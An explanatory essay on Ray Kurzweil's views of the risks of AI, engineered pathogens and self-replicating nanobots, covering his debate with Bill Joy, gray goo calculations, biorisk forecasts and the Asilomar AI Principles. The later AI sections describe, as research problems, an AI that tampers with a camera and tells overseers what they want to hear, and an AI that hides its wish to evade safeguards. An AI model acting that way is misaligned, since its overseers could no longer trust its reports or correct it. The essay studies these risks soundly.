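# Ray Kurzweil on the dangers of AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology in The Singularity Is Nearer

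## The 2024 chapter and the 2005 argument behind it

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and futurist who made the first reading machine for the blind and later joined Google as a researcher. He is best known for predicting the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, which he expects around 2045. He laid out the prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and returned to it in a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, published on June 25, 2024, both from Viking. Both books are mostly about what people stand to gain from new technologies, but each has a chapter near the end on how those technologies could go badly wrong. In those chapters, Kurzweil argues that the dangers are real and that people can manage them.

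The word "singularity" is a metaphor, taken partly from physics, where the known laws break down at the center of a black hole. Kurzweil uses it to mean that people with today's brains cannot picture what comes after, not that change will become infinitely fast. He expects people to start connecting the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud in the 2030s. The computer part would keep growing while the biological part stayed the same, and by 2045 it would have extended their minds many millions of times over. Since a 1999 book, he has expected AI to reach human level by 2029. He bases both dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the sequel as it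 had in 2005.

"Peril", the seventh of the sequel's eight chapters, is twenty pages long and is followed only by a six-page dialogue. David Honigmann's *Spectator* review lists its dangers as nuclear war, new biochemical threats, nanotechnology that reduces the world to gray goo, and AI that runs rogue. A reader's review on the forum LessWrong, *The Singularity Is Nearer by Ray Kurzweil*, gives the same four. In the gray goo scenario, self-replicating nanobots, which are hypothetical molecule-scale robots, consume living matter to copy themselves. Rogue or misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. Kurzweil treats such dangers as existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future.

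In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from the chapter's AI pages for *TIME*, Kurzweil (2024) calls AI "inherently dual-use", meaning that it can be used for harm as well as good. A drone that carries medicine to a hospital cut off by rain could later carry a bomb to the same hospital. Despite the dangers he lists, he concludes that overall "we should be cautiously optimistic." He had by then defended some version of this view for more than twenty years, and his first serious opponent was someone whom Kurzweil himself had alarmed.

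### The argument with Bill Joy

In September 1998 Kurzweil ran into Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, in a hotel bar at Lake Tahoe. Joy was sitting with the philosopher John Searle. Kurzweil and Searle had just debated on stage whether a machine could be conscious, and they picked up where they had left off. Kurzweil also gave Joy part of the manuscript of his next book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. What troubled Joy, once he had read it, had little to do with consciousness. It was the prospect of three technologies, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which both men came to abbreviate as GNR. ("Robotics" here means strong AI, Kurzweil's term for AI at or above human level.)

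In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a cover story for *Wired*, Joy (2000) wrote that he "felt sure" Kurzweil "had to be understating the dangers". His main reason was that engineered germs and nanobots can copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and closely guarded information. Joy thought that GNR would require little besides knowledge, so a small group or even one person could do damage that had once taken a state. He also had little faith in defenses. He compared them to the Reagan administration's missile shield and warned that a protective swarm of nanobots might attack the biosphere it was supposed to guard.

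Joy saw one remaining option, which he called relinquishment: giving up research on technologies that are too dangerous, and with it the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he pointed to the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons, which was followed by international conventions banning biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that relinquishing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder, because companies develop them for ordinary commercial reasons, and inspectors would have to intrude on privacy and trade secrets on an unprecedented scale. He thought the odds justified it. He quotes Kurzweil's estimate that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", which leaves room for a nearly even chance of not making it. Kurzweil added that people always accused him of optimism, and Joy did not find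 the estimate encouraging.

According to Kurzweil, the *New York Times* reported that about ten thousand articles had discussed Joy's essay. In *Promise and Peril*, a short reply for the trade magazine *Interactive Week*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's diagnosis but disputed his remedy. He wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against skeptics who thought the technologies impossible. He had worried about engineered pathogens since the mid-1980s, and had left them out of his first book for fear of giving somebody the idea. Chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, "The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR", reuses much of the reply's wording and expands it to more than thirty pages.

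### Why Kurzweil rejected relinquishment

The 2005 case starts from how technologies come about. GNR, Kurzweil argues, will arrive through hundreds of small steps, each benign in itself. Engineers keep shrinking components, by a factor of about four per linear dimension per decade, and nanotechnology is simply where the shrinking leads. Neuroscientists model the brain in order to treat its diseases, and their models feed into strong AI. For the related claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, he quotes an unnamed "observer" at length and then reveals that it is Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. (He had played the same trick in the 1999 book, with a different passage, and it had unsettled Joy.)

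But Joy had made nearly the same observation, that individually sensible advances add up to great power and great danger, and saw this as a reason for alarm. So the premise alone does not settle much. It is a strong argument against banning a whole field, since a ban would also stop a lot of harmless work, but a much weaker one against forbidding a single late step, such as releasing a machine that can copy itself in the open.

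Kurzweil argues that the work is so widespread that only a worldwide totalitarian government could stop it. Under ordinary competition, he says, holding back would be "economic suicide". He thinks such a government is unlikely because cheap communication undermines dictators, and he credits the defeat of the 1991 Soviet coup more to fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers than to Boris Yeltsin on his tank. Joy's bioweapons example is a problem for the claim that only totalitarianism could stop the work, because states renounced a whole class of weapons without it. The example is also a problem for Joy because, as Kurzweil notes, Soviet weapons programs were engineering new pathogens while the 1972 convention was in force. Governments can evidently make such agreements without a police state, but it is less clear whether they can enforce them on one another.

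Kurzweil argues that a ban some people could evade would leave the world worse off than no ban. Work would move underground, where terrorists and rogue states would hold most of the expertise, and the responsible researchers who might have built defenses would lack the tools. He uses computer viruses as his test case. When they first appeared, people feared they would eventually destroy computer networks. But programmers had free access to the relevant knowledge and worked in an industry with almost no regulation, and they responded quickly to each new virus. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks.

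The comparison is weaker than Kurzweil suggests. Programmers mostly learn from attacks that have already happened, and he writes earlier in the chapter that trial and error will not work for existential risks. He anticipates a related objection, that computer viruses seldom kill anyone. He answers that this is why so many people write them, and that fewer people would create a lethal threat, which would also provoke a far more serious response. This is plausible for most hackers but offers little reassurance about the few people who want mass death.

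Delay also causes deaths, and Kurzweil thinks regulators barely count them. He estimates that each year of delay in treatments for heart disease causes a million deaths in the United States. He also cites Golden Rice, a strain genetically modified to supply vitamin A. By his account, Greenpeace and other campaigners held it up for at least five years, while half a million children a year went blind from lack of the vitamin. These are serious harms, assuming that the treatments work and that the delay was avoidable. But they come almost entirely from medicine and agriculture, and they are strongest as an argument against broad bans in those fields. They are a weaker argument against slowing down a technology that could end the species, because the possible loss from going ahead includes everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later.

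Kurzweil disagrees here with the precautionary principle, which he describes roughly as the view that it is better not to act if nobody knows what an action will lead to and some scientists see even a small risk of something profoundly bad. He agrees that existential risks call for the highest attainable confidence, but denies that stopping provides it, because inaction has its own dangers. He prefers the philosopher Max More's "proactionary principle", which balances the risks of acting against those of not acting. (More had already replied to Joy in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling his thoughts about relinquishment "unrealistic".) Balancing the risks of acting and not acting requires at least a rough idea of the odds. Kurzweil's chapter quotes other people's odds of nuclear war but gives none of his own for a GNR catastrophe.

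### What the two men agreed to give up

By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil were closer in their views than their reputations suggested. Joy was now a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. Kurzweil reports a private e-mail in which Joy said that readers had misunderstood him. He wanted to limit the technologies that are too dangerous, and had never intended a general prohibition. For example, he would ban self-replicating nanotechnology and keep the gene sequences of pathogens off the Internet. He hoped that scientists would adopt such rules voluntarily and internationally, before a catastrophe led to harsher ones. The readers had some grounds for their interpretation, because the *Wired* essay does discuss limiting the pursuit of knowledge, which goes much further than banning a device.

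Kurzweil accepted most of this under the name "fine-grained relinquishment". He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler cofounded, against building anything able to replicate in a natural environment. He also favored a ban on artificial replicators that carry their own copying instructions. He allowed that short, well-defined moratoriums might sometimes be necessary, like the one biologists observed before the 1975 Asilomar conference on gene splicing. He also agreed with Joy about the gene sequences, which is a little surprising because elsewhere in the chapter he argues that restricting knowledge weakens the defenders. There he says that sequencing the SARS virus within thirty-one days made a diagnostic test possible.

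He made two exceptions to the nanobot guideline. One is for probes that explore other planetary systems, which are not a near-term concern. The other is for a planetary "immune system" of defensive nanobots, which he expected would eventually have to copy themselves to keep up with attackers. This second exception is very large, because it would spread self-replicating machines through the natural environment, which the guideline is meant to prevent. Joy had objected to such a system in 2000.

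Kurzweil describes his remaining disagreement with Joy as one of "granularity", meaning how finely to draw the line between what to pursue and what to give up, and he calls it the hardest issue to resolve. In a blurb included in Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, Joy still differs with Kurzweil on "the balance of promise and peril".

### Each defense and the danger that follows it

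Kurzweil rejected a broad ban and proposed keeping defensive technologies at least a step ahead of destructive ones, or at worst "no more than a quick step behind". He told Congress that this work deserved tens of billions of dollars a year. In the longer run, he expected each technology in turn to protect people from the dangers of another.

In Kurzweil's 2005 argument, each technology that protects against one danger creates a greater one. The danger already present in 2005 was engineered viruses, which he expected to remain a threat until the 2020s, when antiviral technologies based on nanobots would become fully effective. As of late 2026, no such nanobots exist. Nanobots would also be dangerous, because someone could build them to replicate without limit. He considered this danger greater than engineered viruses because he expected nanobots to be thousands of times stronger, faster and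 more intelligent than anything biological. He expected strong AI to end this danger in turn, because it would be intelligent enough to keep the defenses ahead of the attackers. But he considered "unfriendly" strong AI a still more compelling existential risk.

The plan also depends on timing. In the sequel, Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and mature nanotechnology in the 2030s. If those dates hold, people will face the greatest danger, AI, while they are still vulnerable to engineered viruses, because the nanobots meant to protect them won't be ready.

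Kurzweil admits that he has no technical defense against unfriendly AI. The safeguards he recommends for nanobots, such as making them fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server, work only because the nanobots are not intelligent enough to get around them. A greater intelligence, he writes, will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. He knew the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of "friendly AI", who argued that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers must get it right the first time. Kurzweil thought such proposals useful for discussion but did not think anyone could yet turn them into a guarantee.

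Kurzweil instead puts his hope in values. He expects AI to grow out of human society and people to eventually carry it in their bodies and brains, so he thinks the best preparation is to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity now. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes of this advice. He would also keep technical progress incremental and the market open, so that each step has to win acceptance from buyers.

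The argument may have bigger problems than vagueness. Buyers can judge whether they like this year's product, but that tells them little about how a far more capable successor will behave. Joy had also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on what might happen in a completely free market: superior robots would compete for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live, and only government intervention would hold that off. The claim that AI will share human values because it "will be us" also depends on people merging with AI as fast as it improves. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity about sixteen years later, with links between brains and computers developing only gradually in between, so for at least part of that time the most capable AI would be separate from any human brain.

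Kurzweil seems to have been aware of the difficulty. The 2005 chapter ends with an imaginary conversation in which he assures the other speakers that strong AI will protect them from malevolent nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, says, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil replies only, "Indeed."

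## Engineered pathogens and self-replicating nanobots

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil explains why nature seldom produces a virus that could threaten the whole human species. Flu and the common cold spread easily but kill only a small share of the people who catch them, while HIV is deadly but spreads much less easily. A contagious, deadly virus with a long incubation period could pass through several generations of carriers before doctors identified the first of them, and quarantine would probably then be too late.

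People have some natural protection against disease because they descend from the survivors of earlier epidemics. Sexual reproduction also keeps populations genetically varied, so a virus that kills one person may spare another. Even bubonic plague left two thirds of Europe's population alive, by Kurzweil's figure. Smallpox comes close to the combination he fears, but it has been around long enough for people to develop a vaccine. He worries that genetic engineering could suddenly introduce a pathogen for which nobody has immunity or a vaccine.

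Two of his examples suggest that existing protections are weak. In Dark Winter, a war game that a Johns Hopkins University center helped to run, the organizers estimated that an attack with ordinary smallpox on three American cities could cause a million deaths. In 2001, Australian researchers working on mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice, produced a strain that the mousepox vaccine could not stop. Neither example is much evidence of how likely an engineered pandemic is, because the death toll in a war game depends on its designers' assumptions about how fast the disease spreads, and mousepox does not infect people. But it is worrying that the Australian researchers produced the vaccine-resistant strain by accident.

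Kurzweil took some encouragement from SARS, which health authorities contained in 2003 with quarantine, face masks and a rapid diagnostic test. He writes that researchers sequenced the virus in thirty-one days, compared with fifteen years for HIV. This overstates the improvement, since researchers published HIV's genome in 1985, four years after doctors first described AIDS. SARS was also fairly easy to fight because, as Kurzweil notes, it did not spread easily through the air, its incubation period was two weeks at most, and most of its victims survived.

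### The Asilomar guidelines and the 1918 genome

Kurzweil's favorite precedent for managing a dangerous technology is the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) at Asilomar, California. The biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg had proposed a pause in the work because of the risk that someone would make an easily spread microbe far more harmful. The pause lasted ten months, and the scientists at Asilomar then agreed on guidelines that required physical and biological containment and ruled out certain experiments. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that biologists had followed the guidelines strictly, with no reported accidents in thirty years. In a 2014 op-ed for TIME, he wrote that there had been no "significant problems, accidental or intentional" in 39 years. His 2024 adaptation for the same magazine still calls the guidelines successful.

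This is a good record, but it covers a narrower problem than the one Kurzweil fears. Containment rules guard against accidents among researchers who accept them. They did nothing to stop the Soviet weapons programs, which were engineering pathogens in the same decades. Laboratory containment also can't keep knowledge from spreading. The altered virus in the mousepox experiment caused no outbreak, but the finding that such a change could defeat a vaccine became public.

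Kurzweil and Joy thought that some knowledge of this kind should not be made public. In 2005 American researchers reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and its full genome went into a public database. That October, the two men called the publication "extremely foolish" in a joint *New York Times* op-ed, "Recipe for Destruction". A federal advisory board had already reviewed the research and supported publishing it, saying it would help other scientists prepare for future pandemics.

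No known attack has used the 1918 genome in the twenty-one years since. This does not show that Kurzweil and Joy were wrong, because such attacks are rare in any case. There may also have been none because a genome is of little use to someone without the laboratory skills to work with it. If so, the risk depends heavily on how long those skills remain scarce.

### What AI adds to the biological danger

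In 2005, Kurzweil forecast that antiviral nanobots would end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s. With three years of the decade left, that forecast has almost certainly failed. He seems to have moved the date, since a review in Business Standard reports that in his 2024 book he expects nanobots in people's capillaries during the 2030s. In the nearer term, he also had hopes for RNA interference, which blocks the expression of chosen genes, including those of a virus. It has since led to drugs for several inherited diseases but not to a general antiviral.

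In 2005 Kurzweil also wanted far more money for antiviral drugs, faster approval of treatments, and random blood testing around the world to catch unknown pathogens early. Shortform's study guide, *1-Page PDF Summary of The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes a similar outlook in the 2024 chapter, where he warns of a "supervirus" that could kill billions of people, whether it came from an attack or a laboratory accident. He places his hopes in common protocols for genetic experiments and better pandemic preparedness. The larger change is in the chapter's AI section, where his examples of misuse include terrorists who use AI to engineer a pandemic. In 2005 he had mostly presented AI as a later danger and as a source of protection from the earlier ones.

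*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that the leading language models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. But carrying out an experiment also takes practical skill, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) identifies as one of the main barriers for novices. It also warns that most research has measured only whether AI helps people write plans. Studies in which novices do the laboratory work have been rare, and many were very short or had ten or fewer participants. So there is strong evidence about what the models know, but much less about what an unskilled person can do with their help.

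Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Over ten years, constant annual rates of 0.3% and 1.5% would mean about a 3% and a 14% chance, respectively, of at least one such epidemic.

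AI had already reached that level. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, tested OpenAI's o3 model with the biosecurity group SecureBio and found that it matched the top team by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. This does not establish that the true risk is now 1.5% a year, because forecasters have almost no record of human-caused epidemics to check their estimates against, and someone who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have pictured a world in which AI had also advanced in many other ways. But their error about the date suggests there may be less time to prepare defenses than they expected.

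In another scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The researchers then added two safeguards to the scenario. AI companies would keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) private and prevent users from bypassing the models' safety rules, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. With both safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the risk AI had added.

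If the experts are right, this is good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that people can manage the danger. But both measures work by restricting access, so they fit the "fine-grained relinquishment" he accepted in 2005 better than his current hope that the powers of AI will be "broadly distributed". They would also be hard to apply everywhere, because developers in several countries still publish the weights of capable models, and people who download those weights can remove the safeguards.

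### The gray goo calculation

Kurzweil worries about nanobots mainly because of how fast they could multiply. Clearing disease from a human body, for example, might take trillions of them. In 2005 he thought the only practical way to make so many was to have them copy themselves, as cells do. Most designs use carbon as the main building material, and living things are rich in both carbon and chemical energy. If the mechanism that stopped the copying failed, or if somebody left it out on purpose, the nanobots could consume living things to make more copies.

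To estimate how long this would take, Kurzweil puts the carbon in all living matter at about 10^45 atoms and the carbon in one nanobot at about 10^6 atoms, so converting all of it would produce about 10^45 / 10^6 = 10^39 nanobots. If the population starts with one nanobot and doubles each time it copies itself, it would reach that number after about 130 rounds, since 2^130 is roughly 10^39. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had estimated that one round would take at least about 100 seconds, so 130 rounds would take at least about 13,000 seconds, or a little over three and a half hours.

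Kurzweil's figure for the carbon in living matter is far too high. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 3 × 10^40 atoms, and Kurzweil's number is more than thirty thousand times larger. His amount of carbon would weigh about twice as much as all the carbon that Freitas attributes to carbonate rock in the Earth's crust. Correcting the mistake makes almost no difference to his result, because the nanobots would need about 115 doublings instead of 130 and would finish about twenty-five minutes sooner. Kurzweil himself says the result is not very sensitive to these inputs.

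The total time is much more sensitive to the copying time, because doubling the copying time doubles the total. The fastest bacteria take fifteen to twenty minutes to reproduce. At that speed, 115 doublings would take between 29 and 38 hours. The 100-second figure is also the hardest to check, because nobody has built such a machine.

Kurzweil notes, however, that nanobots are too small to travel quickly, so an outbreak that began in one place would probably need weeks to circle the globe. In a 2006 talk, *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, he said that people would see such an outbreak coming and could deal with it. He called a two-stage attack the real nightmare. The nanobots would first spread around the world while using only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms, and would then all start multiplying where they were. About fifty doublings, taking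 roughly ninety minutes in total, would complete the destruction. By the 2018 biomass figure, the carbon in all the nanobots at the end of the first stage would weigh about half a kilogram.

The 2024 chapter keeps the gray goo scenario, which could devastate civilization within hours or days, according to Shortform's summary. This timescale fits the copying time Kurzweil gave in 2005 but is shorter than the weeks he then allowed for travel. The summary includes no revised figures.

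### What would slow the nanobots down

Freitas (2000) had already examined the physical limits on such a process, which he calls "ecophagy" (eating the environment), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. The most important limit is heat, because rearranging that much matter would release a great deal of energy. Freitas calculates that nanobots working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around twenty months. To finish in three and a half hours, they would have to release the same heat about four thousand times faster. Faster nanobots run hotter, so monitors could detect them sooner.

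The designs of the time also needed more sulfur than living things or rocks readily supply, and waiting for it could make each round of copying up to 41 times longer. At that rate, 115 doublings would take five or six days. Better designs might need less, so sulfur is a weaker limit than heat. Freitas also thought a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would be so hard to design that it was very unlikely to arise by accident.

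Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could catch every scenario he had examined early enough to respond. This is convincing for a slow outbreak from a single source, but less so for the two-stage attack. Half a kilogram of scattered nanobots would give off hardly any heat until the second stage began, and by then there would be little time to respond. Monitors would therefore have to find the nanobots before the second stage, without relying on heat.

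Drexler, who introduced the term "gray goo" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, told *Nature* in 2004 that he wished he had never used it. By then he and other researchers were arguing that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming, self-replicating machines, since a stationary factory could make the products. Kurzweil agreed about manufacturing but thought the danger remained. He wrote that armies might want self-replicating weapons, and that the defenses might have to replicate too.

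In 2005 Kurzweil expected people to need working defenses against nanobots by the late 2010s. As of December 2026, nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler, let alone a nanobot that can feed itself and reproduce in the wild. Researchers can fold DNA into simple machines and move single atoms with the tip of a microscope, but they are still very far from being able to make gray goo. The delay leaves more time to prepare, but it also means that nobody has built the proposed defenses.

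### Three ways to stop a nanobot

The simplest defense is to keep the nanobots' copying instructions on a secure central server, which the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle calls the "broadcast architecture". Unlike living cells, which carry a complete set of instructions, the nanobots would have to get theirs from the server each time, and the operators could stop sending them if something went wrong. Guidelines from the Foresight Institute add further barriers, such as encrypting the codes, making them expire, and designing replicators to need a material that does not occur in nature.

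Kurzweil thought these measures would probably prevent accidents, but he was much less confident that they would prevent sabotage. Someone could redesign a nanobot to store its instructions and pass them on to its copies, and he noted how easily people had defeated the copy protection on music files. This weakness in the measures is serious because he considered accidents the smaller danger. In the 2006 talk, he compared gray goo to an atomic bomb, which nobody builds by accident.

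Freitas proposed a defense against deliberate attacks in which sensors would detect rogue nanobots and factories already in place around the world would produce large numbers of defenders to destroy them. Neither the factories nor the defenders could copy themselves, so the system could not become gray goo. Kurzweil agreed that this would work in the early stages but doubted that it would last. If the defenders outnumber the attackers by a thousand to one, but the attackers double every 100 seconds and the defenders cannot destroy them faster than they multiply, the advantage disappears in about seventeen minutes. The factories can make more defenders, but the number of factories built beforehand limits their output.

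This is why Kurzweil wanted an immune system of nanobots that could replicate on the spot. Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere. Kurzweil replied that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, and nobody would choose to live without one. But an autoimmune disease harms one person at a time, and natural selection has improved immune systems over hundreds of millions of years of such failures, whereas the first failure of a planetary immune system might leave no chance to improve it.

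Kurzweil raises a further problem in the imaginary conversation at the end of his 2005 chapter. Charles Darwin observes that seeding the world with defensive nanobots looks just like the first stage of the two-stage attack. Kurzweil's character answers that the defensive nanobots are programmed to protect people. When Darwin asks what would happen if a hacker changed the programming, Kurzweil replies, "We'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" He soon concedes that a software virus could turn the system into a "stealth destroyer". The following year Kurzweil returned to the resemblance between the defense and the attack and asked "But how can you tell?", but he left the question open.

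### Whether defense keeps pace with attack

Kurzweil's confidence about both viruses and nanobots depends on a premise he stated in 2003, that defensive technologies "will grow along with the dangers" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century*). There are good reasons to believe this. Research that would help someone design a pathogen also helps others recognize and treat it. Far more people want to stop a pandemic than start one, and they can work openly, with public money.

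Covid-19 was a hard test of the premise. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies designed vaccines within weeks. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorized the first of these that December, faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease. By then the virus had killed about one and a half million people, by official counts. Kurzweil was right that the science would speed up, but trials and manufacturing still took most of a year. He had recognized this problem in 2005, when he wrote that regulation slows medicine so much that people cannot be as confident in it as in defenses against computer viruses. Looser rules would save some time, but companies would still have to find out whether a vaccine works and make billions of doses.

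Attackers also have some lasting advantages. They choose the weapon and when to use it, while defenders have to prepare for many possibilities and protect people everywhere. Kurzweil concedes that there will be no time to devise a specific countermeasure for each new pathogen, which is why he wanted general antivirals. In 2005 he thought it was too early to build specific defenses against nanobots, because people had only a general idea of the threat.

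Whether a defense can be "a quick step behind", which Kurzweil could accept, depends on how quickly the harm spreads. Such a defense may be good enough against a computer virus, where being a day late with a patch usually costs only money. In the two-stage nanobot attack, the second stage lasts about ninety minutes, and most of the damage comes in the last few. A defense would have to be in place around the world beforehand. If Kurzweil is right that only self-replicating defenders could keep up, people would have to release them before seeing the weapon they were meant to stop.

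## Artificial intelligence and the Asilomar AI Principles

Kurzweil's plan to use each new technology to guard against the dangers of another fails for AI. In his 2006 talk, he explained that "the solution has to be more intelligent than the challenge," and people would have nothing that could outwit an AI more intelligent than themselves. If such an AI were bent on destroying them, he said, "there is really not much you can do about it."

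In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". He therefore put his hope in markets and human values rather than in any purely technical strategy, though he admitted that this approach was not foolproof. He also opposed "secretive government programs" to control AI because he thought they would help dangerous uses win out.

### Hibbard's objections

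Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, responded within weeks of the book's publication. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005), he called it a good book that failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. He was puzzled that the section on dangers had scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI.

Hibbard responded to Kurzweil's claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us by asking, "But which of us?" He expected it to be the wealthy and powerful first, who would then decide whether to allow everyone else to follow. He pointed out that nuclear weapons are also built and controlled by "us", and that this is no argument for leaving them unregulated. Without regulation, he thought, the differences in intelligence between people would exceed the difference between people and their pets, while people kept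 all their competitive instincts. This objection would hold even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

Hibbard also asked why Kurzweil trusted the market with AI but not with viruses. That same month, Kurzweil and Joy had objected to the publication of the 1918 influenza genome. Kurzweil could have answered that a government can withhold a genome because it is a single document, whereas strong AI is emerging from many separate projects. That would explain why AI is harder to regulate, but it would not show that AI is safer to leave unregulated.

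Hibbard's last objection was to the claim that a greater intelligence will always get around the safeguards of a lesser one. He wrote that this is untrue if people design the AI not to want to do so. Some people would build AI without such values, so he wanted compliant AI systems to help find and eliminate the others, much as Kurzweil wanted defensive nanobots to fight rogue ones. Hibbard was right that ability alone does not make an AI dangerous. But his proposal requires designers to know whether they have succeeded, and an AI that wanted to evade its safeguards would have a reason to hide it.

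### Getting a model to report what it knows

By 2024 Kurzweil had moved toward Hibbard's position. In the *TIME* adaptation, he wants people to focus on making AI "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing". He also sees promise in "eliciting latent knowledge", a line of technical research that aims to get an AI to report what it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault to explain the problem. The AI considers many plans, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that tampers with the camera could look as good as one that protects the diamond. But to predict the tampering plan's video correctly, the AI must have worked out that the camera would show something false. The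 researchers want to train it to answer truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

People can check the AI's answers only in situations they understand. In those situations, an AI that reports what it knows gives the same answers as one that works out what a person watching the video would believe, so training cannot distinguish between them. Their answers would differ only when a plan was clever enough to fool people, which is when an honest answer would matter most.

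The three researchers hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it is hard. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on the second goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behavior can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

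The theorem rules out a guarantee, but such training might still produce an honest AI, and researchers might also learn to check whether a model is honest by examining its internal workings. So Kurzweil's 2005 view that there is no absolute protection holds up well. But that view does not imply his claim that no technical strategy could work, and his interest in this research suggests that he no longer believes that claim.

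### Passages from 2014

Other parts of the 2024 argument appeared in an op-ed Kurzweil wrote for TIME in 2014, in response to warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. He called work on "our human governance and social institutions" the most important way to keep AI safe, and the 2024 version has nearly the same sentence. In both, he also says that advancing people's ideals has already reduced violence, that there is a "moral imperative" to realize the promise of the technology while limiting the peril, and that it won't be the first time people have succeeded.

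As evidence that violence has declined, the 2014 essay cites the psychologist Steven Pinker, who found that the rate of death in war had fallen by a factor of hundreds in six centuries. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that the largest wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades are weak evidence of a trend. Even if Pinker is right, a decline in violence between people is some reason to expect less misuse of AI, but it is hardly evidence about what goals an AI would have.

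Kurzweil's technical advice in 2014 was thin. He mentioned defining the mission of each AI program and building in encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use. Such safeguards might stop a thief, but not an AI that misbehaves while working for its rightful owner. His move to alignment research is therefore an improvement.

### The 2017 conference and its principles

In January 2017, Kurzweil attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organized it. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research center on existential risk that took part, described the conference as a sequel to the institute's 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The main product of the Asilomar conference was a list of twenty-three principles: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term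 issues. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) now have 5,720 signatures.

Kurzweil mentions in his essay that he attended the Asilomar conference, but not whether he signed the principles. He did sign them. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names him among the signatories, and the technology news site GeekWire had already listed him when there were about 800.

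Kurzweil's signature on the principles is a little surprising. Under principle 10, designers should be able to assure that the goals of highly autonomous AI match human values throughout its operation, but in 2005 he had called it infeasible to ensure this absolutely. Principle 22 requires strict control measures for AI that improves itself, the kind he had thought nobody could control. He may have changed his mind, or he may have read the principles as aims. They state what should happen but not how to achieve it, so a person can sign them without believing that anyone knows how.

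California's legislature endorsed the principles unanimously in August 2018. A member later introduced a resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2023), to support them again as guiding values. The institute acknowledged in 2018 that the principles create no enforceable rules. *Responsible AI* (2026) counts more than 160 similar lists and describes a persistent gap between principles and practice. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) examined nine earlier reviews of the field and found that transparency and accountability were the most common principles, but that few of the reviews described ways to put principles into effect.

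### Explanations that people cannot follow

Two of the four principles Kurzweil discusses concern transparency. Under principle 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Under principle 8, an AI involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that a competent person can audit. Kurzweil says the voluntary commitments leading technology companies made in July 2023 and President Biden's executive order that October closely reflect both principles.

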